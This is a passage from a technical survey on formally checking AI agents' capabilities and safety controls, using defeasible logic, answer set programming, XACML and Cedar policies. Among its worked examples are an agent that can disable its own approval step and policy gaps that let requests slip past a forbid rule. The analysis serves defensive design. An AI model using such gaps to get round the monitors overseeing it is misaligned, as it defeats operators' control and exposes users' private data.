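Most of the remaining violations came from false facts. When the planner used the cube's true position instead of a prediction from camera images, compliance rose to 93%. One rule required the cube to leave the centre if it had entered. The rule took effect 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre.

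Waldner and colleagues also tested the main practical advantage of defeasible rules by adding one partway through a run. The new rule required the cube to return to its starting cell, and it did so in 329 of 400 runs.

Another approach requires policy authors to rank the rules they expect to conflict. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, which checks each tool call and each message between agents against permissions and prohibitions. Its priorities between named rules serve the same purpose as the ranking, although it does not implement defeasible logic. In one example, a company prohibits exports of regulated data, but a higher-priority rule permits them if the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy.

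AgenticRei refuses any action that no rule permits, and any action if the policy engine crashes or times out. Joshi and colleagues give no rule for resolving a conflict between a permission and a prohibition when neither has priority. Rei, the older policy language that AgenticRei builds on, lets policy authors declare a general preference for prohibitions, which would resolve these conflicts. AgenticRei does not yet check policies for conflicts in advance. The prototype answered in under 10 milliseconds on one machine, with simulated credentials. This shows the check is fast enough to run before every action, but the test didn't measure how many harmful actions the policies would stop.

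Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, propose a rule with the third verdict that our example needed. It decides whether an agent may reuse a skill that passed its tests in the past:

- deny, if any hard prohibition applies;
- allow, if none applies, the required evidence is in place and no unacceptable uncertainty remains;
- test or review, in all other cases.

Suppose a refund skill has passed tests for amounts up to $100 in a region that requires no approval, and someone wants to use it for a $150 refund in a region where a supervisor must approve it. The old tests still show that the skill formats its requests correctly, but they don't justify the larger refund, so the verdict is "review". If the supervisor's approval can't be obtained, the verdict becomes "deny". Cho and Gupta present this as a proposal and ran no experiments.

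ErgoAI, a programming system for rules of this kind, lets users choose how to treat conflicts. By default, two opposing conclusions with no ranking between them are both false (Kifer and Swift, 2026, *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System*). In the example with the single conclusion, a user who asked whether `leak` is true would get "no". The RefuteCLP setting makes both conclusions true, so the same question would get "yes". Under either setting, the user should ask about both `leak` and `¬leak`, since matching answers reveal a conflict.

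Kifer and Swift prefer "false" to "undefined" for such conflicts, partly because "undefined" would spread to every conclusion that depends on them. For a safety check, the operator may want that spread. Their benchmarks measure speed on other kinds of rules. ErgoAI took 202 seconds on the largest search it completed, which had 8 million states. That was about five times as long as the Prolog system it runs on.

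### Who justifies the ranking?

The line r5 > r1 assumes that approval prevents leaks by message, and the logic provides no evidence for this. Writing "not approval" into rule 1 makes the same assumption, but a separate line at least gives the operator a place to record the evidence, such as a test in which reviewers received messages containing private data.

If the check accepts only a proof of `¬leak`, lines that rank a control above a route need extra scrutiny, because a wrong ranking can hide a leak. Forgetting such a line only leads to an unnecessary review. For example, adding `a > c` to the example with the single conclusion would produce a proof of `¬leak`, although the agent still has no sandbox.

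Anyone who can edit the ranking can therefore clear a warning without changing a fact or a rule. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) studies this kind of revision, in which only the ranking changes. If one team puts r1 above r5 and another puts r5 above r1, the merged ranking contains a cycle, and the logic may prove both `leak_by_message` and its opposite. A program should check for cycles after every merge.

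Joshi and colleagues describe how companies gradually relax an agent's confirmation requirements until it has far more freedom than anyone decided to give it. In AgenticRei, priorities are part of the policy, so a higher authority can control who changes them. For each decision, the system also records which rule matched and a fingerprint of the policy in force, so an investigator can find out which priorities allowed an action.

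## What can answer set programming find, and at what cost?

Answer set programming finds every set of conclusions that fits the rules and, unlike defeasible logic, doesn't need anyone to rank the rules. It can handle the earlier rule that could not be put into layers, under which an agent that can edit its own settings can switch off its approval step unless that step is active. It can also search, for example for the cheapest controls that make an agent safe.

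An answer set, also called a stable model, is a set that passes a test Gelfond and Lifschitz defined in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988). An operator writes the rules, and a program called a solver looks for sets that pass the test.

### Testing a candidate

To find out whether a set M is a stable model:

1. Delete every rule with a condition "not x" where x is in M.
2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions, but keep the rules they were in.
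3. Compute the closure of the facts under the rules that are left. Logicians call these rules the reduct.
4. M is stable if this closure is exactly M.

In this version of the running example, rule 1 includes "not approval" and rule 2 includes "not sandbox". The agent has all four capabilities and an approval step, but no sandbox. Each of the three candidate answer sets below contains the five facts for the capabilities and the approval step.

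| The candidate also contains | Rules left | The closure adds | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `leak_by_code`, `leak` | 2, 3, 4 | `leak_by_code`, `leak` | yes |
| nothing | 2, 3, 4 | `leak_by_code`, `leak` | no |
| `sandbox` | 3, 4 | nothing | no |

The third candidate fails because assuming that there is a sandbox does not produce one.

Stratified rules have exactly one stable model. The lowest layer has no "not" that depends on another rule, so every candidate that passes the test must match the closure on that layer. The "not"s in the next layer refer only to what is already settled in the lowest layer, so the candidates must agree on that layer too, and the same argument applies to each higher layer. Gelfond and Lifschitz show that this model is the one layered evaluation produces. An operator with stratified rules therefore gains nothing from stable models and can keep using the counter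 algorithm.

The additional power and the additional computation both come from cycles that contain a "not". The rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" have two stable models (also called answer sets), {p} and {q}. Modellers use such pairs to leave a choice open. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026), which uses answer sets as a formal basis for the software around an agent's model, shows with two tiny programs how a single element can also be left open. "p if not not p" has two answer sets, the empty set and {p}, whereas "p if p" has only the empty set. The second result is why two monitors that each wait for the other never run in a stable model.

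### A control that is on in one model and off in the other

Here is the approval step that protects itself:

```
approval, not approval_disabled       →  approval_active
edit_settings, not approval_active    →  approval_disabled
read_private, read_untrusted, send, not approval_active  →  leak_by_message
leak_by_message                       →  leak
```

Suppose the agent has `read_private`, `read_untrusted`, `send`, `edit_settings` and `approval`. The program then has two stable models. In one, `approval_active` holds, so the agent cannot disable the approval step and nothing leaks. In the other, `approval_disabled`, `leak_by_message` and `leak` all hold.

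Both stable models make sense. If the approval step is on, it stops the agent from switching it off, and if it is off, nothing prevents it from staying off. The rules do not specify whether approval starts on or off. A cautious operator should call an agent safe only if no stable model contains a forbidden outcome, so this agent is unsafe until somebody establishes that approval starts on. Numbering the steps of a run would remove the cycle, because the state at step 5 would depend only on the state at step 4, but the operator would still have to supply the state at step 0.

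Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf developed the well-founded semantics at about the same time. It gives a single answer in which each element is true, false or undefined, and we can compute it with the same test. Let S(M) be the closure from step 3. A larger M deletes more rules, which makes S(M) smaller.

- Starting from the empty set, no rule is deleted and every "not" counts as satisfied. S(∅) therefore contains everything that could possibly hold. Here that is the five facts, `approval_active`, `approval_disabled`, `leak_by_message` and `leak`.
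- Applying S to that set deletes every rule with a "not" whose element might hold. The result contains only what must hold, which here is the five facts.
- Applying S again gives the first set again, so the computation stops. Elements in both sets are true, elements in neither are false, and the rest are undefined.

`leak` is undefined here, which is reasonable to treat as a warning. In general, the smaller set grows and the larger set shrinks over several rounds. Each round before the last adds at least one element to the smaller set, so about n rounds are enough. Each round computes two closures, so the total running time is O(n × (n + mk)).

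Everything true under the well-founded semantics is in every stable model, as Kifer and Swift note, and everything false is in none. This makes it a good first check. If `leak` is false, no stable model contains it. If `leak` is undefined, only a search through the stable models can show whether it is in all, some or none of them. Suppose exactly one of two reviewers is on duty at any time, and both overlook the same kind of leak. Then `leak` is in both stable models, but it is undefined under the well-founded semantics because who is on duty is also undefined.

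### When there is no stable model

Now suppose an alarm fires whenever sending is active, and cuts off sending when it fires:

```
send, not alarm                               →  sending_active
sending_active                                →  alarm
read_private, read_untrusted, sending_active  →  leak_by_message
leak_by_message                               →  leak
```

If a candidate contains `alarm`, step 1 deletes the first rule, and nothing produces `alarm`. If it doesn't contain `alarm`, the first two rules produce it. So no candidate is a stable model. Gelfond and Lifschitz's smallest example of this is the single rule "p if not p".

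No stable model then contains `leak`, but only because no stable model exists, so the claim is vacuously true. A program that reports "safe" whenever it finds no model with a leak would pass this agent. In reality, the first message goes out before the alarm can stop the second, and one message is enough to cause a leak.

The alarm rules can also keep a solver from reporting leaks that don't depend on the alarm. Suppose the agent also has `run_code` and no sandbox. Rules 2 and 4 then lead to `leak` without the alarm. A solver would report this leak if the alarm rules were absent, but with them there are no stable models, so the leak is missing from the results. Under the well-founded semantics, `leak` is still true, because only the elements that depend on the cycle are undefined.

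An analyst therefore needs two runs of the solver:

1. Run the rules without any safety question, to check that a stable model exists.
2. Add a constraint that discards every model without a forbidden outcome, and run them again.

| First run | Second run | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| no model | not needed | the rules contradict each other and need repair |
| model found | model found | unsafe, and the model shows how the leak happens |
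| model found | no model | safe, if the rules and facts are right |

In the notation of most solvers, the constraint for the second run is `:- not leak.`, a rule with no conclusion that discards any model in which its condition holds. An operator who thinks of leaks as forbidden could easily write `:- leak.` instead, which discards every model that contains a leak. With the self-protecting approval step, the solver would then discard the second model and return the first, and the agent would look safe because the operator had ruled out leaks in advance.

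The first run has to cover every configuration that the operator wants to assess. The alarm rules have a stable model for an agent without `send`, so testing only that agent would not reveal the problem. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) uses a policy language in which a policy is consistent if it has an answer set in every state of the agent's environment, and categorical if it has exactly one in every state. By these definitions, the alarm rules are not consistent. The self-protecting approval step is consistent but not categorical, so its rules leave something undecided in at least one state.

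Some agent systems already allow deployment when a solver finds no solution. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model drafts policies for an agent's actions, and a solver looks for gaps and conflicts. Each solution is a counterexample that prompts another revision, and the policies go into use only when no query has a solution. A contradiction in the encoding could also leave every query without a solution, so such a check should include at least one query that is expected to have one.

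### What the search costs

A program can test a candidate with one closure, but there may be 2ⁿ candidates. Deciding whether a stable model exists is NP-complete for ordinary rules. The problem is in NP because a stable model is a short proof that one exists. It is NP-hard because a program can encode any list of clauses. A pair of rules like "p if not q" and "q if not p" sets each variable, and a constraint enforces each clause. The program then has a stable model exactly when all the clauses can be true together.

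Disjunctive rules, such as "a or b if c", make the problem harder. *Logic programs with propositional connectives and aggregates* (2008) cites Marek and Truszczyński (1991) for the complexity bound on ordinary rules and Eiter and Gottlob (1993) for the bound on disjunctive ones. A disjunctive reduct can have several minimal solutions, so testing a candidate means checking that no proper subset of it also satisfies the reduct, and this check alone can be coNP-complete. The whole problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response.

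| Rules | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| stratified | is `leak` in the one stable model? | O(n + mk) |
| any ordinary rules, well-founded semantics | is `leak` true, false or undefined? | polynomial |
| ordinary | is there a stable model? | NP-complete |
| ordinary | is every stable model free of `leak`? | coNP-complete |
| disjunctive | is there a stable model? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

In return for the computation it requires, answer set programming is very general. According to *On the Expressibility of Stable Logic Programming*, rules without function symbols can express every search problem in NP, meaning every problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

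These bounds are for rules without variables. Most solvers first replace each rule that has variables with all its cases, a step called grounding. Grounders also simplify during this step, and *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026) describes how the grounder gringo shortens the list of cases without changing the answer sets. *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics* (2025) explains that, without simplification, the grounded program's size is at most proportional to the original program's size times dᵛ, where d is the number of objects and v is the largest number of variables in one rule.

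Memory can therefore run out before the search begins. Semmelrock and Friedrich (2026), in *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem*, gave several systems one hour and 32 GB of memory to place items in cabinets and cabinets in rooms. The standard systems, which ground everything first, handled at most 400 items. One constraint applies to every pair of items combined with every pair of cabinets, so with 400 items and 80 cabinets it has about 252 million cases. Alpha, a system that grounds rules only as needed during the search, reached about 2,100 items, while real problems of this kind can have 30,000.

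That was a configuration problem rather than a security model, but choosing controls for a large fleet of agents has a similar structure. A single agent with a few dozen capabilities is far from these limits, and its rules may need no variables. Kifer and Swift's ErgoAI avoids grounding by using the well-founded semantics, but this leaves choices undefined.

### Choosing the cheapest controls

So far the operator has supplied the controls for the solver to check, but a solver can also choose them. Suppose the agent has all four capabilities and the operator has three controls available: the approval step, the sandbox and a `quarantine`, in which a separate model without tools reads messages from strangers and passes on only a few fixed fields. We assume that the quarantine works, so it blocks both routes. We weight each control by the hours of work lost to it per week.

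```
unsafe_set(message).    unsafe_set(code).

control(approval).      cost(approval, 4).
control(sandbox).       cost(sandbox, 2).
control(quarantine).    cost(quarantine, 5).

blocks(approval, message).      blocks(sandbox, code).
blocks(quarantine, message).    blocks(quarantine, code).

{ install(C) } :- control(C).
blocked(U) :- install(C), blocks(C, U).
:- unsafe_set(U), not blocked(U).
:~ install(C), cost(C, N). [N@1, C]
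```

The line with curly brackets is a choice rule, which lets the solver install or leave out each control. The next line finds which minimal unsafe sets the chosen controls block, and the constraint after it discards any choice that leaves any of those sets unblocked. The last line is a weak constraint, which adds the cost of each installed control to a total that the solver minimises, without discarding any choices. The C in its brackets makes the solver count controls separately even when their costs are equal.

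With three controls there are eight combinations, few enough to solve by hand.

| Installed | Still open | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | message, code | discarded |
| `approval` | code | discarded |
| `sandbox` | message | discarded |
| `quarantine` | none | **5** |
| `approval`, `sandbox` | none | 6 |
| `sandbox`, `quarantine` | none | 7 |
| `approval`, `quarantine` | none | 9 |
| all three | none | 11 |

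The program has five stable models, and the one with the lowest cost includes only the quarantine. If the operator needs a sandbox for other reasons, the sandbox adds no cost, and approval plus sandbox then has the lowest cost, 4.

Choosing the controls is a hitting-set problem. For each minimal unsafe set, we list the controls that block it, which are approval or quarantine for the message route and sandbox or quarantine for the code route. The chosen controls must include at least one from every list. As we saw earlier, it is easy to check whether such a selection (a transversal) is minimal, meaning that no control can be removed. Finding the transversal with the lowest total cost is NP-hard. For example, approval and sandbox together are minimal, but quarantine alone blocks both routes and costs less.

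A quick alternative is the greedy method, which repeatedly picks the control that takes the fewest hours per newly blocked set. It starts with the sandbox, which takes 2 hours per set, compared with 2.5 for the quarantine and 4 for approval. The message route is still open, and blocking it takes 4 hours with approval or 5 with the quarantine, so the method adds approval. The total is 6 hours instead of the minimum of 5. In general, the greedy total is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times the lowest possible total, where d is the largest number of sets that one control blocks. This sum grows like the logarithm of d. It is 1.5 for d = 2 and about 14 for d = 1,000,000. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP.

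An operator with a very long list of minimal unsafe sets doesn't have to write it out. The program can instead contain the constraint `:- leak.` and the original rules, with conditions such as "not install(approval)". The constraint is correct here because the solver is choosing what the operator will install, whereas the earlier use was a mistake because the unknown was a fact about the world.

Integer programming, which optimises a sum subject to linear conditions, can solve the same problem. Tang (2008) used it in *Complex Attack Analysis and Safeguard Selection* to find the cheapest countermeasures that stop every attack on a computer network. Each countermeasure disables a rule. The prototype handled simulated networks with thousands of machines. Tang found that the level of detail in the network model could drastically change the running time, so merging similar machines may help more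 than using a faster solver.

### A stronger guarantee that does not hold

*Safety is Non-Compositional* offers a better guarantee for a related greedy method. An agent that may acquire k more capabilities picks them one at a time, always taking the one that enlarges the closure most. Spera claims that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. This would follow if closures had diminishing returns, meaning that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one.

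The paper's three-element example contradicts this, because u₂ adds one element on its own but two once u₁ is present. The example also contradicts the cited theorem that the proof relies on, which says that the size of the closure has diminishing returns in every finite closure system. In matroids, a special kind of closure system, the size of the smallest set with the same closure has diminishing returns, rather than the size of the closure.

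The greedy method can do much worse than 63%. Suppose u₁ and u₂ together produce 100 new elements, while w₁ and w₂ each produce one. With two picks, the method takes w₁ and w₂, because each adds itself and the element it produces, while u₁ or u₂ alone adds only itself. It gains 4 elements, but picking u₁ and u₂ would have gained 102. An auditor who used this method to find the most powerful additions to an agent would miss the combinations that the paper warns about.

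Spera also claims in the abstract that the 63% guarantee holds for a greedy defence against an attacker who adds rules, but the section on future research lists practical defences with such guarantees as an open problem.

If each control blocks its minimal unsafe sets without help from other controls, the number of sets blocked does show diminishing returns. Having other controls in place never increases the number of new sets that a control blocks. The greedy method's choice of k controls therefore blocks at least 63% as many sets as the best choice of k. But one unblocked set is enough for a leak, so a high percentage doesn't make the system safe. The guarantee fails again if blocking some route takes two controls together, such as a log and a person who reads it, because neither blocks the route alone.

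### Controls that work against every attack

The program for the cheapest controls left out the attacker because each minimal unsafe set already describes an attack. If attackers also have choices, the operator needs controls that prevent a leak whatever the attacker does. Adding a choice rule for the attacker and keeping the constraint `:- leak.` would not find such controls, because the solver searches for one combination of choices that avoids a leak. It would return "install nothing", together with an attacker who does nothing.

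Testing a set of controls against the worst attacker is often easy. If the attacker's actions can only help the attacker, the worst attacker takes all of them, and computing one closure is enough to test the controls. If some actions rule out others, as crashing a service rules out using it, the test can require a search through all the attacker's options. Choosing the controls then requires a second search on top of that, which in general puts the problem in the same complexity class as disjunctive rules, Σ₂ᵖ.

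*Stable-Unstable Semantics* (2016) gives a way to write such questions as two programs. The first makes the operator's choices, and the second searches for an attack given those choices. A solution is a stable model of the first program for which the second has no stable model. Deciding whether a solution exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Vacuous safety is a worse danger here, because a contradiction in the attack program makes every set of controls look sufficient, so the optimal choice appears to be to install none. Before trusting a result, the operator should check that the attack program finds an attack when there are no controls.

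A practical method alternates between the two searches. In the example with three controls, the first proposal is to install nothing, and the attack search finds the leak by message. The next proposal is approval, which blocks that route at the lowest cost, 4. The attack search then finds the leak by code. Quarantine is the lowest-cost way to block both routes, and no attack remains. The method needed only the routes it found, although in the worst case it may go through a very large number of them.

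Some models avoid the second level because the attacker's best move is easy to compute. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) describes an earlier method for graphs in which each attack step has a probability of success and the defender tries to minimise the success probability of the attacker's best path. Taking logarithms turns the product of the step probabilities into a sum, so a linear programme can find the best path exactly. The method combines this programme with the defender's choices in one optimisation problem, which standard integer programming solvers typically solve in under four minutes on graphs with 20,000 nodes.

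### Defence trees and agent tools

Bistarelli, Peretti and Trubitsyna (2008), in *Analyzing Security Scenarios Using Defence Trees and Answer Set Programming*, translated trees of attacks and countermeasures into rules. Unlike the attack–defence trees described earlier, their trees have countermeasures only at the leaves, and no attack can cancel them. The translation works from the top:

- The root needs protection.
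- If an attack requires all of its steps, protecting against one of them is enough.
- If any one of several attacks would succeed, all of them need protection.
- Each attack step at a leaf needs at least one of its countermeasures.

Their example is a company server with customer data, six attack steps and 13 countermeasures. They report 90 answer sets, but the printed rules have 80. There are five minimal ways to cover stealing a root user's password and corrupting that user, one of which is an identification token that protects against both. There are two ways to cover each of the two remote attacks and four ways to prevent theft of the server itself, which gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 80.

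To choose among the answer sets, Bistarelli and colleagues rank the attacks by danger and the countermeasures for each attack by preference, for example by price. This avoids estimating costs in money, which they consider difficult and often unreliable. But a ranking doesn't show that two cheap controls together may cost more than one expensive one. In a related paper, *Modeling and selecting countermeasures using CP-net and Answer Set Programming*, Bistarelli, Fioravanti and colleagues give a small example in which countermeasure *a* alone stops three attacks, but the method prefers *b* and *c* together because *c* is the best countermeasure against the most dangerous attack. They suggest that future versions consider the number of countermeasures.

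The order of the measures sometimes matters too. *Specifying and Reasoning about CPS through the Lens of the NIST CPS* (2022) finds mitigation plans for cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical equipment. A choice rule picks exactly one action at each step, and a constraint requires the system to meet the chosen concerns at the end, so each answer set contains a working plan. An operator could plan the replacement of one control with another in the same way, applying the constraint at every step so that the agent is never left unprotected.

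In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) use answer set programming to decide which tools to admit for an AI agent and which calls to allow. One sample rule refuses any tool that can both run shell commands and access the network. They tested the system on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with the same descriptions. Using evidence from descriptions, system calls and observed effects, it reached 88% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.86 for refusals (F1 combines the share of malicious tools caught with the share of refusals that were correct). These scores correspond to refusing six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. Evidence from source code revealed more risky behaviour, but also led the system to refuse more harmless tools with broad capabilities.

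Ravindran and Deochake also compared three ways to apply the policy to tool calls: answer set rules, hand-written checks with risk scores, and a language model that interpreted the policy. Each classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Removing the rules about combinations of tools and about differences between declared and observed behaviour reduced accuracy substantially. In this test, the content of the rules mattered more than the formalism. The sample rule has no "not" and no choices, so a Datalog engine could evaluate it just as well.

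## What do deny-overrides access policies contribute?

An access policy is a list of rules that permit or refuse requests. Each request specifies an actor, an action and a resource, such as an agent sending a file to an outside address. Companies have long used such policies for staff and software, and some now place them between an agent and its tools. They are a natural way to represent controls because an operator can add a refusal without editing any permission.

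A request often matches several rules, sometimes written independently by different people. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for access policies, gives the example of personal data. The person concerned may set part of the disclosure policy, and the company that stores the data may set the rest. If one part permits a disclosure and the other refuses it, XACML resolves the conflict with a combining algorithm chosen by the policy author. Under deny-overrides, one refusal outweighs any number of permissions. Permit-overrides does the reverse. Under first-applicable, the first matching rule decides, so the result depends on the order of the rules.

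### Deny-overrides in XACML

Every XACML rule has an effect, either "Permit" or "Deny", and may have conditions. The rule returns its effect if the conditions hold and "NotApplicable" if they don't. If the program cannot evaluate the conditions, for example because a database is down, a Deny rule returns "Indeterminate{D}" and a Permit rule returns "Indeterminate{P}", where the letter shows what the rule might have returned. A policy made of several rules can also return "Indeterminate{DP}", meaning that either answer was possible.

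To combine the results, deny-overrides goes down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

1. If any result is Deny, return Deny.
2. If any result is Indeterminate{DP}, return Indeterminate{DP}.
3. If there is an Indeterminate{D} and also a Permit or an Indeterminate{P}, return Indeterminate{DP}.
4. If there is an Indeterminate{D}, return Indeterminate{D}.
5. If there is a Permit, return Permit.
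6. If there is an Indeterminate{P}, return Indeterminate{P}.
7. Otherwise, return NotApplicable.

Suppose one rule permits an agent to send email and another refuses any message that contains customer data.

| Permitting rule | Refusing rule | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Permit | NotApplicable | Permit |
| Permit | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{DP} |
| NotApplicable | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{D} |
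| NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |

In the third row, the service that recognises customer data is down, so nobody knows whether the refusal should have applied. The algorithm does not default to Permit. The program that enforces the decision then determines what happens to the message. A "deny-biased" program lets a request through only on an explicit Permit, while a "permit-biased" one blocks it only on an explicit Deny.

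NotApplicable needs the same care. OASIS warns that many web servers treat it as permission, which is dangerous when the same thing can be written in several ways. For example, a web address can spell a character as a percent sign and a code, so a rule that denies one spelling may miss another. OASIS recommends turning NotApplicable into Deny. A catch-all Deny rule under deny-overrides can't do this, because it would override every Permit. The usual solution is to put the whole policy inside a second algorithm, deny-unless-permit, which returns Permit if it receives one and Deny otherwise.

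### Cedar, where silence means refusal

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, has only one way to combine policies. As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar*, it allows a request that satisfies at least one "permit" policy and no "forbid" policy, and refuses any other. In their example, a to-do list app has one policy that permits any user to create a list and another that forbids interns from doing so. An intern's request to create a list satisfies both policies, so Cedar refuses it.

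Cedar always answers either "allow" or "deny", so it has no separate result for errors. If a policy fails during evaluation, for example because it refers to missing information, Cedar ignores the policy. Ignoring a broken permit is cautious, but ignoring a broken forbid lets the request through if any permit matches it, whereas XACML would have returned Indeterminate{DP}. To help prevent such errors, Cedar offers an optional validator that checks policies against a description of the application's data before anyone uses them.

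In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report proofs of seven properties in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs about them. They proved that a request is refused if any forbid policy is satisfied or if no permit policy is, and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. They also proved that a policy that passes the validator never causes a type error, as long as the requests and data match the schema used for validation.

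These proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, but customers run a separate version written in Rust. The developers therefore run both versions on millions of random inputs and look for differences. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed another 21. Neither the proofs nor the testing can show whether a company's policies match its intentions.

Cedar has a compiler that translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To compare two sets of policies, the solver searches for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. Cutler and colleagues show how this catches a plausible mistake in a to-do app. Somebody tidies up the policies by deleting the forbid policy for interns and adding an exception for interns to the permit policy. But the permit policy also let users see their own lists,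 so interns lose that ability too. The solver finds an intern who could see their lists before the change but not after it.

Such questions took an average of 75.1 milliseconds to translate and solve on Cutler and colleagues' example applications. For the equivalence question, the solver finds a difference whenever there is one and never reports a false one. In 2024 the proof of this was on paper, and *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) has since presented a compiler verified in Lean. AWS has released analysis tools that policy authors can use to check whether a change grants any new permissions or whether a new policy accidentally refuses everything.

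### Reach grows with permissions and shrinks with refusals

A deny-overrides policy allows every permitted capability except those it also refuses. If P is the set of permitted capabilities and D the set of refused ones, the agent starts with P \ D and can reach cl(P \ D).

Adding a permission can only enlarge P \ D, and therefore the closure, while adding a refusal can only shrink them. An operator can therefore make an agent safer by adding a refusal to the model, which was not possible with any element of the original model.

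To apply this to the running example, we need the finer capabilities from earlier. The approval step denies `send_unapproved`, the ability to send messages without anyone's consent. The sandbox denies `connect`, programs' ability to use the network. Rule 1 now requires `send_unapproved`, and rule 2 requires both `run_code` and `connect`.

```
permitted(x), not refused(x)  →  allowed(x)
approval                      →  refused(send_unapproved)
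sandbox                       →  refused(connect)
```

For an agent with permission for all five capabilities, the verdicts are:

| Controls | Capabilities left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | all five | unsafe: both routes |
| `approval` | all but `send_unapproved` | unsafe: leak by code |
| `sandbox` | all but `connect` | unsafe: leak by message |
| both | `read_private`, `read_untrusted`, `run_code` | safe |

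A deny-overrides policy still requires only one closure computation. The program marks the permitted capabilities, unmarks the refused ones and runs the counter algorithm on those still marked. This takes O(p + n + mk) steps for p permissions and refusals in total, n elements, and m rules with at most k preconditions each. The example has five permissions, two refusals, eight elements and four rules with at most four preconditions each, so the bound is 7 + 8 + 16 = 31 steps.

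Deny-overrides policies are stratified rules with a single "not" in a fixed place. Because of that restriction, some useful properties of the monotone model still hold as long as the refusals stay the same. Removing a permission never makes an agent unsafe, and the quick test for minimal unsafe sets works. The model also records why a capability is missing. If the operator switches off the approval step, its refusal disappears and `send_unapproved` returns without anyone having to remember to restore it.

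When to subtract a refused capability depends on how the refusal is enforced. Suppose the operator refuses `connect`, but the agent can edit the sandbox's settings, and under one of the model's rules this gives it `connect`. If the refusal is just a setting chosen at installation, `connect` should be subtracted only at the start, so that the rule can add it back to the closure. If a separate program checks every connection as it happens, the refusal still holds, and the closure algorithm should skip `connect` wherever a rule would produce it. Either method needs only one run of the algorithm.

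The other mistake is to pool the agents' permissions and refusals before subtracting, because one agent's refusals would then cancel another's permissions. The operator has to subtract each agent's refusals from that agent's permissions first, then pool what remains.

### An approval has to go inside the refusal

So far the approval step has refused unapproved messages, and we have assumed that sending approved ones is a separate capability. A real policy has to handle both with the same `send` action. Under deny-overrides, it can't do this by forbidding all sending and then permitting approved messages, because the forbid overrides the permit and the agent can't send a message even after a person has approved it.

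The exception has to go into the forbid itself. In Cedar this looks as follows:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
unless { context.approved };
```

The context is extra information sent with the request. If `approved` is false, the forbid applies and Cedar denies the request. If it is true, the forbid does not apply and the outcome depends on the permit.

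If the request has no value for `approved`, the forbid policy fails with an error, Cedar ignores it, and the permit policy lets the message through. The policy author can prevent this by writing `context has approved && context.approved`, which is false when the value is missing. The validator requires this check if the schema marks `approved` as optional.

Another option is to leave out the forbid, put the condition in the permit and rely on Cedar to refuse everything else. The table compares the options.

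| Policies | Approved | Not approved | No value for `approved` |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbid `send`; permit `send` when approved | refused | refused | refused |
| only: permit `send` when approved | allowed | refused | refused |
| permit everything; permit `send` when approved | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| permit everything; forbid `send` unless approved | allowed | refused | allowed |
| the same, with a check that the value exists | allowed | refused | refused |

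A conditional permit works well on its own, but any broader permit makes it pointless. When several teams share a policy, a conditional forbid is the better choice, provided that it cannot fail, because it holds no matter how many permits other people write.

OASIS warns about rules that permit access "unless" something is true, and recommends avoiding them where possible. For example, if a rule permits access unless the customer is a credit risk, a customer whose record is unavailable gets access. In another example, everyone in an engineering department except secretaries may change the source code. If the department merges with one that calls its secretaries administrative assistants, those assistants can change the code too. "Forbid unless approved" is safer because missing information leads to a refusal, provided the policy's author has included the check.

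In defeasible logic, the operator could have added a higher-ranked exception without changing the refusal. Under deny-overrides, nobody can lift a refusal by adding a permit or editing a ranking, so an auditor can find all the exceptions to a refusal by reading that refusal alone. But if the legal team and the security team have each written a refusal that covers the same message, an approval lets the message through only if both refusals make an exception for it.

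### Policies on a commercial agent platform

AWS sells a service built on Cedar for companies that run agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the service checks each request from an agent to a tool at a gateway outside the agent's code. Users can write a policy in ordinary language, and the service can convert it to Cedar. A policy can also depend on the details of the tool call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that lets a particular user process refunds only below $500.

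The gateway that AWS describes blocks everything until a policy permits it. The protection this default provides depends on the first permit someone writes. In an insurance example from HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), the operator first permits all authenticated users to call any tool on the gateway. A forbid policy then stops policyholders from calling the claims-summary tool, which only adjusters and administrators should use.

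This is convenient, but the broad permit effectively turns default refusal back into default permission. If somebody adds a new tool to the gateway, it automatically enters P, in the notation above, and every policyholder's agent can call it until somebody adds it to D by writing another forbid. An operator can avoid this by listing the permitted tools one by one, which takes more work.

### Research systems that refuse

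Palumbo and colleagues use deny-overrides in FORGE, their Datalog monitor. If the rules derive `Deny` for an action, FORGE blocks it. If they derive `Allow` but not `Deny`, the action goes ahead. If they derive neither, FORGE applies a default that the operator chooses, whereas refusal by default is built into the Cedar language.

One of its policies is almost a copy of rule 1 from the running example:

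```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

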